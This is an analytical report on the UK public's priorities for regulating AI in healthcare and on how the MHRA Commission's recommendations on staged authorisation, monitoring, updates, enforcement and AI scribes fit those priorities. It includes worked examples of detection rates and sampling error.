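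### No worse care for any group

A tool can meet the accuracy standard on average and still harm some of the people it is meant to help. Suppose 90 of the 100 patients with cancer belong to a larger group and 10 to a smaller one, such as an ethnic minority or people with a particular disability.

| | Cancers | Found by the radiologist | Found by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 90 | 72 (80%) | 81 (90%) |
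| Smaller group | 10 | 8 (80%) | 6 (60%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 80 (80%) | 87 (87%) |

The tool finds seven more cancers than the radiologist overall, but patients in the smaller group would be worse off than before. A regulator who looked only at the bottom row would approve it. Under the participants' principle, no average improvement would justify using the tool for everyone in this form.

Now suppose the tool found eight of the ten cancers in the smaller group. Nobody would get worse care than the radiologist provided, so the tool would satisfy the principle as the MHRA words it. But it would create a gap by finding 90% of cancers in the larger group and 80% in the smaller one, where the radiologist found 80% in both. *Trust in AI matters more than efficiency to the public*, an article on the research in HSJ, a trade magazine for health service managers, describes the public's demand as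 "equal treatment for all patients". This version of the tool would not meet that stricter standard.

The two standards can lead to opposite decisions. Blocking the tool until it works equally well for everyone would protect equality, but the radiologist would miss nine cancers in the larger group. Allowing it would mean those cancers are found and would create a new inequality in the health service. Thornton and colleagues list widening inequalities among the risks of AI, which suggests that they would want regulators to consider the gap between groups as well as the minimum.

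Either standard is difficult to test. With only ten cancers in the smaller group, the difference between finding six and finding eight could easily be chance. A reliable test would need several dozen cancers, which at one cancer per hundred X-rays means images from several thousand members of the group. Manufacturers could speed this up by searching for stored images, but the groups most at risk often have the fewest records. Testing for fairness is therefore another reason the participants' priorities would take time to meet.

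### What participants expected after approval

Participants wanted continuous monitoring, clear accountability, and regulators who could intervene if problems emerged. They did not want regulators to rely solely on a decision made before a tool goes into use.

A monitoring system that waited for complaints would be slowest to find the X-ray tool's most dangerous errors. When the tool raises a false alarm, the patient has another scan, which usually reveals the mistake within weeks. A missed cancer may not be discovered until the patient comes back with symptoms, perhaps a year or more later, and then somebody has to connect the diagnosis with the old X-ray.

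Hospitals could watch for earlier warnings, such as a change in how often the tool flags X-rays. If it normally flags 6% and the figure jumps to 10% in the week after a software update or the arrival of a new scanner, something has probably changed. Where a radiologist also reads the images, their disagreements with the tool provide a running record of how well it is working. Hospitals would lose that record if they removed the radiologist, which is a practical reason for keeping some human readings even if the tool proves very accurate.

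Monitoring protects patients only if someone acts on the results. In this example, the regulator might restrict the tool to scanners it still works with, require the manufacturer to correct it, or take it out of use.

### What the Health Foundation wants policymakers to take from this

The Health Foundation's central message to policymakers is that they cannot take public support for AI for granted. Thornton and colleagues emphasise trust, safety and accountability in regulation, and point to the difficulty of assessing, monitoring and overseeing AI tools once the NHS has them.

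When the report came out, Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, said in the MHRA press release that the regulator's role was key, but that the "real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to implement and monitor AI safely at the scale now needed. This shifts some of the responsibility from the MHRA to the NHS. A regulator can require a hospital to track how an X-ray tool performs, but the hospital needs staff who can interpret the results and computer systems that can link an image to a diagnosis made a year later.

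The point about capacity seems to be mainly the charity's own judgement. Dixon (2026) had already stressed stronger evaluation and oversight and a system-wide approach in *How to seize the growing opportunities of AI and technology ahead*, published in April, five months before the report. But the point also follows from what participants asked for, because continuous monitoring and oversight of every use would take a lot of work, most of it done by the NHS.

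### How much weight the findings can bear

Seventy-eight people are too few to measure public opinion. Even if Ipsos had chosen them at random from the whole population, any percentage would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. They were also willing to give up their time to discuss AI regulation, which most of the public might not be. Ipsos sensibly reports what participants "generally" thought and gives no percentages.

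A group of 78 people is much better at revealing what views exist than at measuring how common they are. If 5% of the population hold a particular concern, a random group of that size has about a 98% chance of including at least one person who holds it. For a concern held by 1%, the chance is only about 54%. The workshops therefore probably aired most of the common arguments, but they could easily have missed problems that affect small groups of patients. The Commission's separate focus groups with young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities partly made up for this.

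The MHRA says the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. The Censuswide and KnowledgePanel samples add up to 12,241, so if the total includes both, nearly all of those people were survey respondents. Workshop participants made up less than 1%. But they were the only broad cross-section of the public to spend several sessions on the subject, so their conclusions deserve attention out of proportion to their number.

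After hearing from experts and discussing real tools, participants were no longer typical of the public, many of whom do not know where the NHS uses AI. Their principles are a guide to what people may want once they understand the choices, but do not reliably predict how patients will react to an AI tool that nobody has explained to them.

The information that participants received matters for the same reason. Participants supported "risk-proportionate" regulation and monitoring throughout a product's life, which are regulators' terms for ideas that were familiar in policy circles well before March 2026. The workshops covered several regulatory approaches, so participants may have endorsed these ideas after someone presented them. Support given after discussion is still evidence of what the public wants, but it is weaker evidence than if participants had raised the ideas unprompted.

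Another weakness is that no group met in Scotland or Northern Ireland. Those two nations have about 11% of the UK's population, so a random sample of 78 people would have included eight or nine from there. People there probably care just as much about accuracy, but they might well have said different things about accountability, because each nation runs its own health service and Northern Ireland follows EU device law. The national surveys covered the whole UK but explored these questions in less depth.

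The Commission's representatives also helped to design the workshops and were invited to observe every in-person discussion, and the Health Foundation and Ipsos briefed core commissioners on the results. The MHRA supported the sessions too, according to its *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026). This involvement made sense, since research that ignores the decisions a regulator faces is of little use to it. But it gave the Commission some influence over which questions participants discussed, and people may speak more politely about regulation when the regulator's advisers are in the room.

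The Commission's involvement matters most for the findings that suited it. Denniston had called for proportionate regulation and public reporting of safety problems in routine care months before the workshops, so it is not surprising that participants who discussed the Commission's questions favoured rules matched to risk and monitoring after approval. The ranking of speed is more persuasive because the Commission had made "fast" one of its three aims, yet participants told it that speed should wait until accuracy and oversight were assured. National surveys with different samples and questions had similar results, including one by King's College London in which the Commission had no part.

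## Focus groups, open submissions and earlier studies

The workshops were too small to include every kind of patient, and the surveys covered only questions their designers had thought of. The Commission also had focus groups with people whom public consultations tend to miss, submissions that anyone could send, and a review of earlier UK research. This evidence mostly has different weaknesses from the surveys and workshops, so agreement between them lends some support to a finding.

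### Young people, carers and people with a learning disability

National Voices, a coalition of health and social care charities, held focus groups for *Good regulation for AI in healthcare* in three two-hour online sessions in March 2026. The 26 participants were 11 people aged 16 to 25, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. The MHRA commissioned the work to reach groups that standard deliberative exercises may under-represent.

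Participants discussed an AI scribe, a system that triages patients and books appointments, and a diagnostic tool. For each one, they weighed safety against innovation, speed against scrutiny, equity against efficiency, and transparency against commercial interests.

All three groups put safety first and were more relaxed about administrative tools than about diagnosis, triage or treatment. They judged a tool by how bad an error would be, whether anybody would notice and correct it, and who would suffer. The second test adds to the idea of risk-based regulation because some errors are harder to notice than others. A patient will probably spot an impossible date in an appointment letter, but may never see that an AI summary has left out an allergy.

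The groups differed in what they wanted done about errors:

- People with a learning disability were the most demanding. They drew red lines around high-stakes decisions, would tolerate far fewer errors, and said one serious mistake could easily destroy trust.
- Carers were more practical. They asked for clear benchmarks, professional oversight and a way to stop a tool that was causing harm, but disagreed among themselves about how much speed to give up for reassurance. They also doubted that AI could pick up emotional context.
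- Young people feared that a health service under pressure would use AI to take shortcuts. They wanted the rules in place before widespread adoption, and testing on a wide range of people.

The young people's answers may help explain why the youngest adults in the surveys used chatbots the most but were also the most likely to oppose AI in clinical decisions. The worries they raised included undisclosed use of AI, private companies and data protection, none of which goes away as people get used to the technology. Emma Rigby, who runs the Association for Young People's Health, a partner in the project, told National Voices that people too often assume the young are "enthusiastic for all things digital". But eleven people are too few to confirm this explanation, and they wanted AI to stay under human control, whereas young adults in the Focaldata survey were the least likely to insist that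 a professional review every decision.

A triage system could be equally accurate for everyone who completes its questions and still fail people who can't understand them. Accuracy tests would miss this equity problem, which the focus groups raised. People with a learning disability described barriers of this kind in digital-first services, and carers warned of a two-tier system unless patients had another way to access services. Participants saw exclusion as unsafe for patients as well as unfair.

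The sessions took place online, which made it easier for many carers and disabled people to attend but left out anyone without internet access. The discussion of digital exclusion therefore probably didn't include the people most at risk of it. The Health Foundation reached some of them in its 240 telephone interviews, but these used survey questions rather than open conversation.

### The Call for Evidence

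The MHRA ran a Call for Evidence, an online questionnaire that anyone could answer, from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026. It received 761 responses, 511 from individuals and 238 from organisations. Every question was optional, and 12 respondents did not say which they were.

The MHRA (2026) reported that 77% of the patients and members of the public who responded called the current rules "somewhat loose" or "too loose", while 65% of industry respondents called them "somewhat restrictive" or "too restrictive". Health professionals were more likely to call the rules loose (52%) than restrictive (37%), while health care providers were more likely to call them restrictive (48%) than loose (38%).

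The first figure, 77%, is a share of the people who chose to respond, and those with strong views had more reason to do so. It therefore can't be read as the share of the public who think the rules are too loose. Suppose that 30,000 of a city's 100,000 adults think the rules are too loose. If one in 100 of them responds, and one in 700 of the other 70,000, then 300 people will say the rules are too loose and 100 will say otherwise. That is 75% of respondents, when the true figure for the city is 30%. A larger city with the same split of opinion and the same response rates would produce more responses but still give 75%.

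Weighting the answers could not properly correct for this, because the MHRA asked individuals for their role, gender and ethnicity but not their age, education or region. The combined group of patients, the public and health professionals was also small, at about 300 people (59% of individual respondents), so the 77% probably represents fewer than 230.

The question's wording is also a problem. The MHRA asked respondents to rate the framework's "impact on innovation", but defined "too loose" as risking patient safety and "somewhat loose" as lacking necessary controls, so many people were probably rating safety instead. No option suited someone who thought the system was slow to approve good tools and poor at catching bad ones. There was also no "unsure" option, although most of the public knows little about these rules.

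The industry figure has similar problems. A company stuck in the approval process has more reason to write in than one that got through easily. The MHRA also counted each submission once, whether it came from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the trade body techUK, Privacy International or a very small firm. Some submissions reflected many people's views. For example, the Patients Association surveyed patients to inform its response, according to the Rural Services Network's *Have Your Say on How AI Is Regulated in Healthcare* (2026).

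Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) shows a better way to use volunteers' answers. Healthwatch, which collects patients' experiences of care, commissioned a representative YouGov poll of 4,039 adults and separately invited people to describe what had happened to them. Because the poll measured opinion, Healthwatch needed the 44 stories it received only to show what patients had experienced.

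Like those stories, the Call for Evidence is most useful for revealing problems and concerns that set questions can miss. Some respondents did not know that the Yellow Card scheme already covers AI devices, a practical problem that an attitude survey would not have found. Others raised the environmental impact of AI, which was not among the topics the MHRA had suggested, and some objected to companies profiting from NHS data without a fair return to the public. Some also questioned whether AI belonged in certain health care settings, which workshop participants had not been asked.

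Comparing the groups is informative, even if the exact percentages are not. On data governance and privacy, 82% of patients and the public thought the current framework insufficient, compared with 37% of industry respondents. But in every group reported, between 61% and 68% thought it insufficient on post-market surveillance, and between 57% and 65% on clinical evidence. Companies had an interest in saying that the present rules were adequate, so their criticism on these two points is more persuasive than the patients'.

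The groups also disagreed about how far reform should go. In most of them, a majority wanted significant reform but not a complete overhaul. Among patients and the public, 34% wanted significant reform and 35% wanted to replace the framework entirely.

Denniston and Hughes, the Commission's chair and deputy chair, wrote in the foreword to the MHRA's summary of responses that views become "more nuanced" when people explore real examples and practical trade-offs. Comparing the Call for Evidence with the workshops does not show whether this is true. Ipsos recruited workshop participants to resemble the population, while respondents to the Call for Evidence chose to respond, so the workshop participants may have been more moderate from the start. To test the claim, researchers would have had to question the same people before and after the discussions.

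An open online meeting on 20 May 2026 also had a self-selected audience. The MHRA counted 928 registrations, 363 live participants and 180 questions, many of them about safety, accountability and the monitoring of AI after approval. People can ask about an issue without saying what they want done about it, so the meeting is weak evidence of public priorities.

### Earlier research

The Health Foundation carried out a rapid review of UK studies of public attitudes published since 2020. It screened 503 papers and included 32. In most of them, a majority of participants found AI in health care acceptable, particularly when it supported professionals instead of replacing them. The most common condition was human oversight. Other common conditions included evidence that the tool works, data security, equity and the ability to explain a result, though the findings were not always consistent.

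A finding from "most studies" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it counts each paper equally, whether it involved a few dozen volunteers or a national survey. The Health Foundation acknowledges that the quality of the studies varied widely and that samples were often small and unrepresentative. Few studies asked about regulation directly, so most of the review's findings on it are inferred from what people said about trust and safety.

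Most of the studies also used hypothetical scenarios, and people may not predict their own reactions well. In the Focaldata survey, most people whose GP had used a chatbot during a consultation had felt comfortable, but many people without that experience thought they would not. AI may be less alarming in practice, or GPs may mainly use it with patients who don't mind. Experience can also reveal problems that a scenario leaves out. Healthwatch began its research because patients had reported that AI scribes were causing errors in their medical records.

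A University of York study, *Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025), provides a check from outside the Commission's programme. The researchers collected the views of 20 people in late 2024 through interviews and long questionnaires. They published the results three days before the MHRA announced the Commission, so neither body could have shaped the questions. One of the five researchers worked for Microsoft Research.

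The researchers chose people at high risk of unequal treatment rather than a representative sample of the population, and 17 of the 20 participants placed themselves in at least one minority or marginalised group. Participants were cautiously optimistic about medical AI, but all of them had concerns about "sociotechnical harm", which arises from the way people and institutions use a system, even when the software works as intended. One of the researchers' examples is an automated triage system that can't handle a patient's accent or speech impediment.

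Everyone expressed concern, which is unsurprising in a study about harm. Their specific worries are more informative, and included discrimination, privacy, loss of autonomy, poorer standards of care, and exclusion through disability, language, cost or lack of technical skill. This closely matches what the National Voices groups said about access, although a different team had asked different people more than a year earlier. A second rapid review by the Health Foundation, of 16 studies on how to classify the harms of AI, likewise found that these harms go well beyond physical injury, but it found little evidence from real-world use.

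Townsend and colleagues found that participants saw responsibility for addressing these harms as shared, but placed it mainly with regulators. Focaldata's respondents were more likely to blame the professional than the regulator for a problem missed on a scan. The two results are compatible, because people can expect a regulator to prevent harm in general and still blame a professional who misses a problem on a particular scan.

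### Who the 12,000 people were

The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, which the MHRA described as the largest engagement of its kind on health technology regulation in the UK. The press release does not break down that total, but the published numbers allow a good estimate of the breakdown.

| Source | People |
|---|---|
| Censuswide survey, members of the public | 8,000 |
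| Censuswide survey, NHS staff | 2,027 |
| KnowledgePanel survey | 2,214 |
| Call for Evidence | 761 responses |
| Open meeting, live participants | 363 |
| Discussions with professional bodies | 117 |
| Health Foundation workshops | 78 |
| National Voices focus groups | 26 |
| **Total** | **13,586** |

The three survey samples make up about 90% of the total. The MHRA may have counted only these, since they already exceed 12,000, or it may have added some of the other groups. It almost certainly included all three samples, because everything else adds up to only 11,372 without the KnowledgePanel survey and 11,559 without the NHS staff. It cannot have also included the Health Foundation's 2024 survey, because that would have taken the total past 20,000.

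The table leaves out two roundtables on monitoring and liability, which 26 organisations attended, and the MHRA's consultations with its own patient and public group, for which no attendance figure is available. Including them would change the overall picture only if attendance had been very large.

"Gathered" overstates the Commission's role in the largest survey. About 10,000 of the 12,000 people were answering a survey that the Health Foundation already ran every year. The charity surveyed the public and NHS staff mainly in August and September 2025, and the MHRA launched the Commission on 26 September, so most had probably finished before the Commission existed. Their answers are still good evidence, and the Commission was right to use them. But Denniston's statement that "we have heard from more than 12,000 people" suggests that the Commission consulted them itself, which it did not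 do for most of them.

Excluding the surveys, the engagement reached about 1,350 participants, many of them professionals or companies. Only 104 members of the public discussed regulation at length, in the workshops and focus groups. The headline figure includes the surveys, but the MHRA's introduction to the recommendations does not mention them. It lists the Call for Evidence, the deliberative events, the work with seldom-heard groups and the roundtables.

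### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

The best-supported finding is that people want a human professional to remain in charge of clinical decisions. It appears in both Health Foundation surveys, the workshops, the focus groups, the Call for Evidence and the earlier studies. The main exception is the Focaldata survey, in which about a quarter of people would accept unreviewed decisions from a system at least as accurate as a professional. These sources are not fully independent, since the Health Foundation or the MHRA was involved in most of them, but many of the earlier studies had no connection with the Commission.

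Support for monitoring after approval is also broad, though it comes mainly from people who had thought about the subject. Workshop participants, focus groups and all the main groups in the Call for Evidence wanted more monitoring. The surveys provide little evidence on this because they mostly asked about conditions for starting to use a tool.

The evidence is less consistent on explainability. KnowledgePanel respondents made it a priority, while the Censuswide sample was evenly split between preferring explainable tools and preferring accurate ones. The National Voices groups cared more about who would be held responsible for harm than about technical explanations, but they wanted to know when AI was in use and what it was doing. Some of the inconsistency may arise because "explainability" can mean either a plain account of a tool's role or a technical account of how it reached a result.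 Surveys that don't separate the two meanings will probably keep getting mixed answers.

Views on data also seem to conflict. In the Focaldata survey, slightly more people were comfortable than uncomfortable with the NHS using anonymous records to train AI, yet most patients and members of the public who answered the Call for Evidence strongly disagreed that current data rules were sufficient. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap. People can also be willing to share data but unhappy with the rules on who may profit from it.

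The most important disagreement is over speed. In June 2026 the MHRA (2026) said one of the key themes of its evidence was the need to balance tight regulation against moving quickly so that patients benefit sooner. That is a fair summary of the contributions as a whole, but different groups wanted different things. Industry complained most strongly about restrictive rules, and health care providers did so to a lesser extent. Members of the public valued shorter waits, but they generally put safety first in the surveys, workshops and focus groups.

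## Approval, monitoring and enforcement compared with public priorities

The Commission and the public largely agree that regulators should keep checking a tool once it is in use. The recommendations fit the public's priorities less well on two other points. Some new models could reach patients before they are fully proven to be accurate, and some widely used products could stay outside device law, although workshop participants wanted robust oversight of every use.

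### Staged authorisation

The Commission wants the MHRA to allow limited, supervised use of new AI models before full authorisation. The MHRA compares this to learner drivers' L-plates. Part of the reason is the pace of AI development. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June that regulation has historically assumed a long development time, as with medicines, but that AI develops much faster. The health technology news service HTN reported these remarks in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

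From the descriptions that HTN and the MHRA give, a new model would go through roughly four steps:

1. The manufacturer finds a health care provider that can show it is ready to use AI safely.
2. The provider's staff use the model in patients' care under close supervision, with more risk controls than usual.
3. The partners collect evidence of how safe the model is and how well it performs in everyday care.
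4. If the evidence is good enough, the model receives fuller authorisation and more providers can use it.

The government has committed to "exploring" this route, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), so the details could still change.

There is a good case that staged authorisation would supply the real-world proof that participants asked for. Gathering that proof means using a device on some patients first, and staging limits how many. Under the present rules, a device that passes its assessment can go on sale to every hospital at once, so a fault that the assessment missed could reach all of them. With staged authorisation, the fault would first appear in a few hospitals whose staff were looking for faults. The opt-in surveys left out this kind of middle option.

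The argument against staged authorisation is that it would give some patients access while accuracy was still in doubt, whereas participants wanted speed only after accuracy and oversight were assured. The MHRA says the design should give UK patients "world-first access to promising new models", but patients who get access first cannot benefit from evidence gathered in other countries.

Which of these is right depends mostly on what the tool replaces during the supervised stage. Suppose an X-ray tool found 85 of every 100 cancers in stored images but finds only 70 in real hospitals, where a radiologist finds 80. A hospital could try it out in two ways:

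| | Radiologist reads every X-ray before seeing the tool's answer | Radiologist reads only the X-rays that the tool flags |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 100 | At least 80 | At most 70 |
| Wait for a result | No shorter | Shorter |

Under the first arrangement, a tool that performs worse than expected does little harm beyond some unnecessary scans after false alarms, as long as it cannot overrule the radiologist. The hospital learns how accurate the tool is, and patients benefit from its speed only later, if it passes, which matches the public's priority of accuracy before speed. The second arrangement reverses that order, and at least ten more patients in every hundred with cancer would be harmed before the hospital discovered that the tool was worse than expected.

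The Commission's emphasis on close supervision suggests something like the first arrangement. But the MHRA's press release presents the proposal as a way to give patients faster access, and the first arrangement would speed up access very little, so there will be pressure to relax it. The choice is also harder in a hospital without enough radiologists to read every X-ray.

The supervised stage must also be large enough to measure the tool's accuracy. If it covers 10,000 X-rays that include 100 cancers, and the tool detects 70 of them, the 70% detection rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. That is barely precise enough to distinguish a poor tool from one as good as the radiologist. With 50,000 X-rays and 500 cancers, the margin falls to about four points. Tight limits on use therefore protect patients but delay the evidence. A regulator that wants to act quickly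 may be tempted to accept the smaller sample.

Good results in the first hospitals may not carry over to others, because providers that can demonstrate readiness for AI will probably have better computer systems and more specialist staff than most. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, makes the general point that asking whether a model is safe is necessary but not enough, and that a hospital also has to ask whether its own staff are using the system safely for the purpose at hand. On that view, evidence from three well-equipped teaching hospitals would justify extending an AI tool to similar hospitals, but a struggling district hospital would need some supervised use of its own.

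It is also unclear whether early supervised use would count as research. If it did, an ethics committee would normally review it and patients would usually have to consent. If it counted as ordinary care, neither would necessarily happen. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, told the Commission that people need more clarity about when AI-related activities count as research (*HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare*, 2026). Patients whose scans are used to judge whether a tool is good enough might reasonably expect to be asked for consent.

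Finally, a model that fails has to be withdrawn. This may be difficult once a hospital has reorganised its staff around the model, and neither the hospital nor the manufacturer will be keen to call the trial a failure. An early authorisation that expired on a fixed date would help, because the manufacturer would have to produce good evidence to keep the model in use, and the MHRA would not have to prove that it was bad.

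### Regulatory sandboxes

The Commission also recommends more use of regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator and companies work through a new product's problems in controlled conditions. The MHRA already runs one, the AI Airlock, which it launched in spring 2024. According to the MHRA's *AI tools that could detect diseases earlier selected for next phase*, seven manufacturers took part in the second phase, with products that included a tool meant to cut the time for bowel cancer tests from weeks to minutes.

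The Airlock sandbox mainly helps the MHRA learn what its rules should require, while a staged authorisation would put a particular model into use. The sandbox is therefore much easier to reconcile with the public's wish for caution, but it is small. The MHRA says the Department of Health and Social Care has given the programme £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029. If each year's money covered seven products, each would get about £170,000. The funding is enough to study a few difficult cases closely, but far too little to supervise the market.

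The third phase, which opened for applications in October 2026, will examine how to monitor devices after hospitals start using them. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) quotes Denniston calling this an early sign of a "shift in practice" towards regulation throughout a product's life. The topic suits the public's priorities, because participants said clearly that they wanted monitoring but had no reason to work out how hospitals should do it.

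### Monitoring once a tool is in use

The Commission's proposals on monitoring are the closest match to what participants wanted. They include more regular reports on how devices perform, a process for manufacturers to report declining performance and emerging risks, and better sharing of this information.

Performance reports would fill a gap in the present system, which relies heavily on people noticing and reporting incidents. ABHI, a trade body for health technology companies, told the MHRA that traditional enforcement suits tangible failures, but software causes harm indirectly, through misleading outputs, bias or users trusting it too much. It argued that regulators need to monitor performance instead of waiting for a "smoking gun".

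Haris Shuaib, the chief executive of Newton's Tree, told the MHRA that the company monitors AI in the NHS every day and finds that performance can change once a system is in routine use. Newton's Tree sells monitoring, so Shuaib has a commercial interest in saying this, but the claim is consistent with what regulators and researchers have said about AI behaving differently from place to place.

One recommendation could nevertheless depart from the public's position. The Commission says the MHRA should "continue to tailor" surveillance after sale so that it is proportionate to a device's risks, benefits and "related uncertainty" (Robinson, 2026, *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*). Participants had accepted lighter rules for low-risk tools only if oversight stayed robust, but the Commission would also make oversight lighter for some tools.

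The two positions may be compatible in practice if spot checks count as robust oversight of simple tools. The reference to uncertainty also helps reconcile them, because a new tool with little evidence behind it could get close attention even if its risk class were low. But if the MHRA relaxed requirements for low-risk tools both before and after sale, it would remove the safeguard that made participants willing to accept looser requirements before sale.

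The Commission is firmer about identifying which software a hospital is using. It says the MHRA should "introduce mechanisms" to identify AI devices after deployment, including version control, a record of each version of the software and where it is running. Monitoring would not work well without this. If hospitals send in 30 reports about a tool over three months, that may look like ordinary background error. But if 24 of the reports concern the latest version, and it handled only a fifth of the cases, the update is the likely cause, and the manufacturer can withdraw it while leaving the older version running.

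The Commission also wants improvements to the Yellow Card reporting scheme. Greater awareness would help, since some respondents to the Call for Evidence did not know that the scheme covers AI. But a better form cannot help patients who do not know that AI was involved, or doctors who never learn that a summary left something out. Yellow Card reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to measure, but they cannot reliably show how often a tool fails, because their number depends on how many people notice a problem and report it. Meeting participants' wish for continuous monitoring therefore depends more on the performance reports.

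### Managed updates

Requiring a new approval for every update would be the most cautious policy, but it could leave hospitals using an outdated model while a better one is under review. According to HTN, the Commission argues that AI models need "ongoing upkeep and timely updating" to remain safe, and that the current framework makes this difficult. It wants the MHRA to set out clear ways to authorise changes in advance.

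The likely tool for this is the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make updates within an agreed scope without a full reassessment. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* explains that the 2002 regulations do not yet formally provide for these plans, but that the regulator supports their use.

Airlock participants also tested combining such plans with monitoring, according to the NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*. If monitoring showed that a tool's performance was slipping, this would trigger a change that the plan already allowed, and further monitoring would check that the updated tool still worked as intended. The combination worked well, but the tests used scenarios, so they are better evidence that the idea is coherent than that busy hospitals can carry it out.

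A plan's value depends on how much it allows. The NHS raises the question of whether a manufacturer should be able to replace a tool's underlying large language model with a newer version under an existing plan. The newer model may be better on average and still fail in new ways. Suppose a company tests both models on 2,000 patient records:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with any error | 40 | 25 |
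| Summaries that leave out an allergy or a current medicine | 2 | 10 |

A plan that required only a lower overall error rate would allow this update even though it would put patients in more danger than before. The plan would also have to set separate limits for the most serious errors and include a quick way to restore the old model. A manufacturer can foresee some of these errors when writing the plan but probably not all of them, which is a good reason to treat replacing a whole language model as a larger change than a routine adjustment.

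The surveys did not ask about updates to AI, and someone who wants accuracy above all could support or oppose quick updates. The participants' principles seem to allow pre-agreed changes if a regulator has approved the limits and someone checks the results. The MHRA has promised to publish, by December 2026, draft guidance on managing changes.

### Fines and other powers

The Commission recommends stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including fines for manufacturers that do not meet their legal obligations. This matches participants' wish for regulators who can step in when problems emerge.

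ABHI's evidence gives the recommendation some support, even though the trade body represents companies that could have to pay the fines. It told the MHRA that enforcement could be stronger and had been "especially low-visibility" for products whose makers declare their own compliance. This position is consistent with its members' interests, because companies that spend money on following the rules lose business to competitors that ignore them. ABHI says regulation "loses its levelling function" without credible enforcement.

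A fine is a weak deterrent if the regulator seldom finds the offence. Suppose a company saves £200,000 a year by neglecting to monitor its product, and has a one in ten chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed £2 million to make neglect unprofitable. If the MHRA caught half of the offenders, a fine of just over £400,000 could have the same effect. More inspections might therefore do more for patients than higher penalties, and would also find problems that honest companies had missed.

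Fines also come after something has gone wrong. When a tool starts missing cancers, patients first need somebody to restrict it or switch it off. Participants probably had this in mind when they asked for regulators who could intervene. Fines are better suited to companies that hide problems or repeatedly fail to report them.

### Which products the rules cover

All of these proposals apply only to products that are medical devices. The Commission's first recommendation therefore concerns how the MHRA decides whether AI software is a device and, if so, its risk class. The MHRA plans to consult on both questions in 2027.

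The Commission and the public want much the same thing on risk classes. HTN reports that the Commission found many AI products on the market as Class I devices on their makers' own declaration, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks and benefits. Some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration before hospitals use them. The Commission wants a classification system that accounts for clinical risk and for changes over a product's life, while treating low-risk devices proportionately.

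Such a system would fit the public's wish for rules matched to risk better than the present one, in which manufacturers benefit from judging their own products to be low-risk. Moving the riskier products out of Class I would require an outside assessor to review them, which would add time and expense for manufacturers, especially small ones. The public ranks evidence above speed, so it would probably accept the delay, although nobody has asked people about this change.

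The definition of a device is a harder problem, because clarifying it could extend or reduce oversight. The MHRA would supervise more products if it stated that software which summarises medical information is a device. Ruling that such software is not a device would give companies the certainty they want but leave patients with less protection. Classing the software as a device, or overseeing it in some other way, would fit the public's principles better.

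Robinson also quotes the Commission's recommendation that the MHRA "should consider" regulating software according to its functions. This is weaker than the recommendation on version control, but it could matter more. A single product may now book appointments, take notes and suggest diagnoses. If the rules treat it as one thing, either the notes get more scrutiny than they need or the diagnoses get less. Regulating by function would let the MHRA require strong evidence for the diagnostic part and much less for the booking part. But functions affect each other. A diagnostic feature that works from automatically written notes will repeat any mistakes in them, so a regulator that examined only that feature could miss the cause of its errors.

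### An AI scribe as an example

AI scribes show how much depends on where the law draws the line. The MHRA has published guidance on ambient voice technology, which HTN quotes. Under it, some scribes fall outside device law if their makers intend them solely for transcription, summarising conversations, drafting letters or suggesting clinical codes (the standard labels for conditions and treatments in a patient's record) for a clinician to review. The position therefore changes with what the maker says a scribe is for:

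| What the scribe does | Position under current rules | What the Commission's proposals could change |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation | Can be outside device law | Probably little |
| Summarises the consultation, drafts a letter or suggests codes for review | Can be outside device law | Depends on the new definition of a device |
| Suggests a diagnosis or treatment | A medical device, probably above Class I | More performance reporting, version control, managed updates and fines |

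Suppose a patient tells a GP about a severe penicillin allergy, and the scribe leaves it out of a referral letter. The GP is running late, reads the letter quickly and signs it. A hospital doctor who relies on the letter could then prescribe penicillin.

If the scribe is a device, its maker has a legal duty to monitor its safety. Under the Commission's proposals, a report of the error would also identify the software version, other hospitals' reports could reveal a pattern, and the maker could be fined for failing to meet its legal duties. The omission is just as dangerous if the scribe is not a device, but then none of this applies, and the company can replace the language model overnight without an agreed plan.

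The clinician's review is then the main protection for patients, and it is part of the reason such products can stay outside the law. The MHRA advises users of these scribes to consider carefully what information and practices they need to deploy them safely. Its *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) similarly described safety and accountability as a responsibility that developers, users and the wider health system share, whatever a product's legal status. The Commission's leaders had written in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* summary that governance, oversight or training might deal with some concerns better than national regulation.

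A GP practice knows how its own staff use an AI scribe, which an approved body that examined the software a year earlier does not. Putting every note-taking tool through full device assessment would also delay a use of AI that the public is comparatively relaxed about.

But a single practice cannot find rare errors. If it checks 300 letters and finds no serious omissions, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 100. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, it would have to check about 3,000 letters without finding any serious omissions, then repeat the check after the next update. Few practices could do this, but a national body could do it easily by pooling small samples from several hundred practices.

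Rare errors matter when a tool is widely used. Robinson reports that NHS England Midlands has agreed a deal with Heidi, a supplier of ambient voice technology, for a tool that 1,239 GP practices and more than 70,000 clinicians in 15 trusts will soon use. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose 70,000 clinicians each used a scribe for ten consultations a day, and one draft in 1,000 left out something important, or 700 drafts a day. If clinicians caught nine out of ten of these, 70 faulty documents would still enter patients' records every day.

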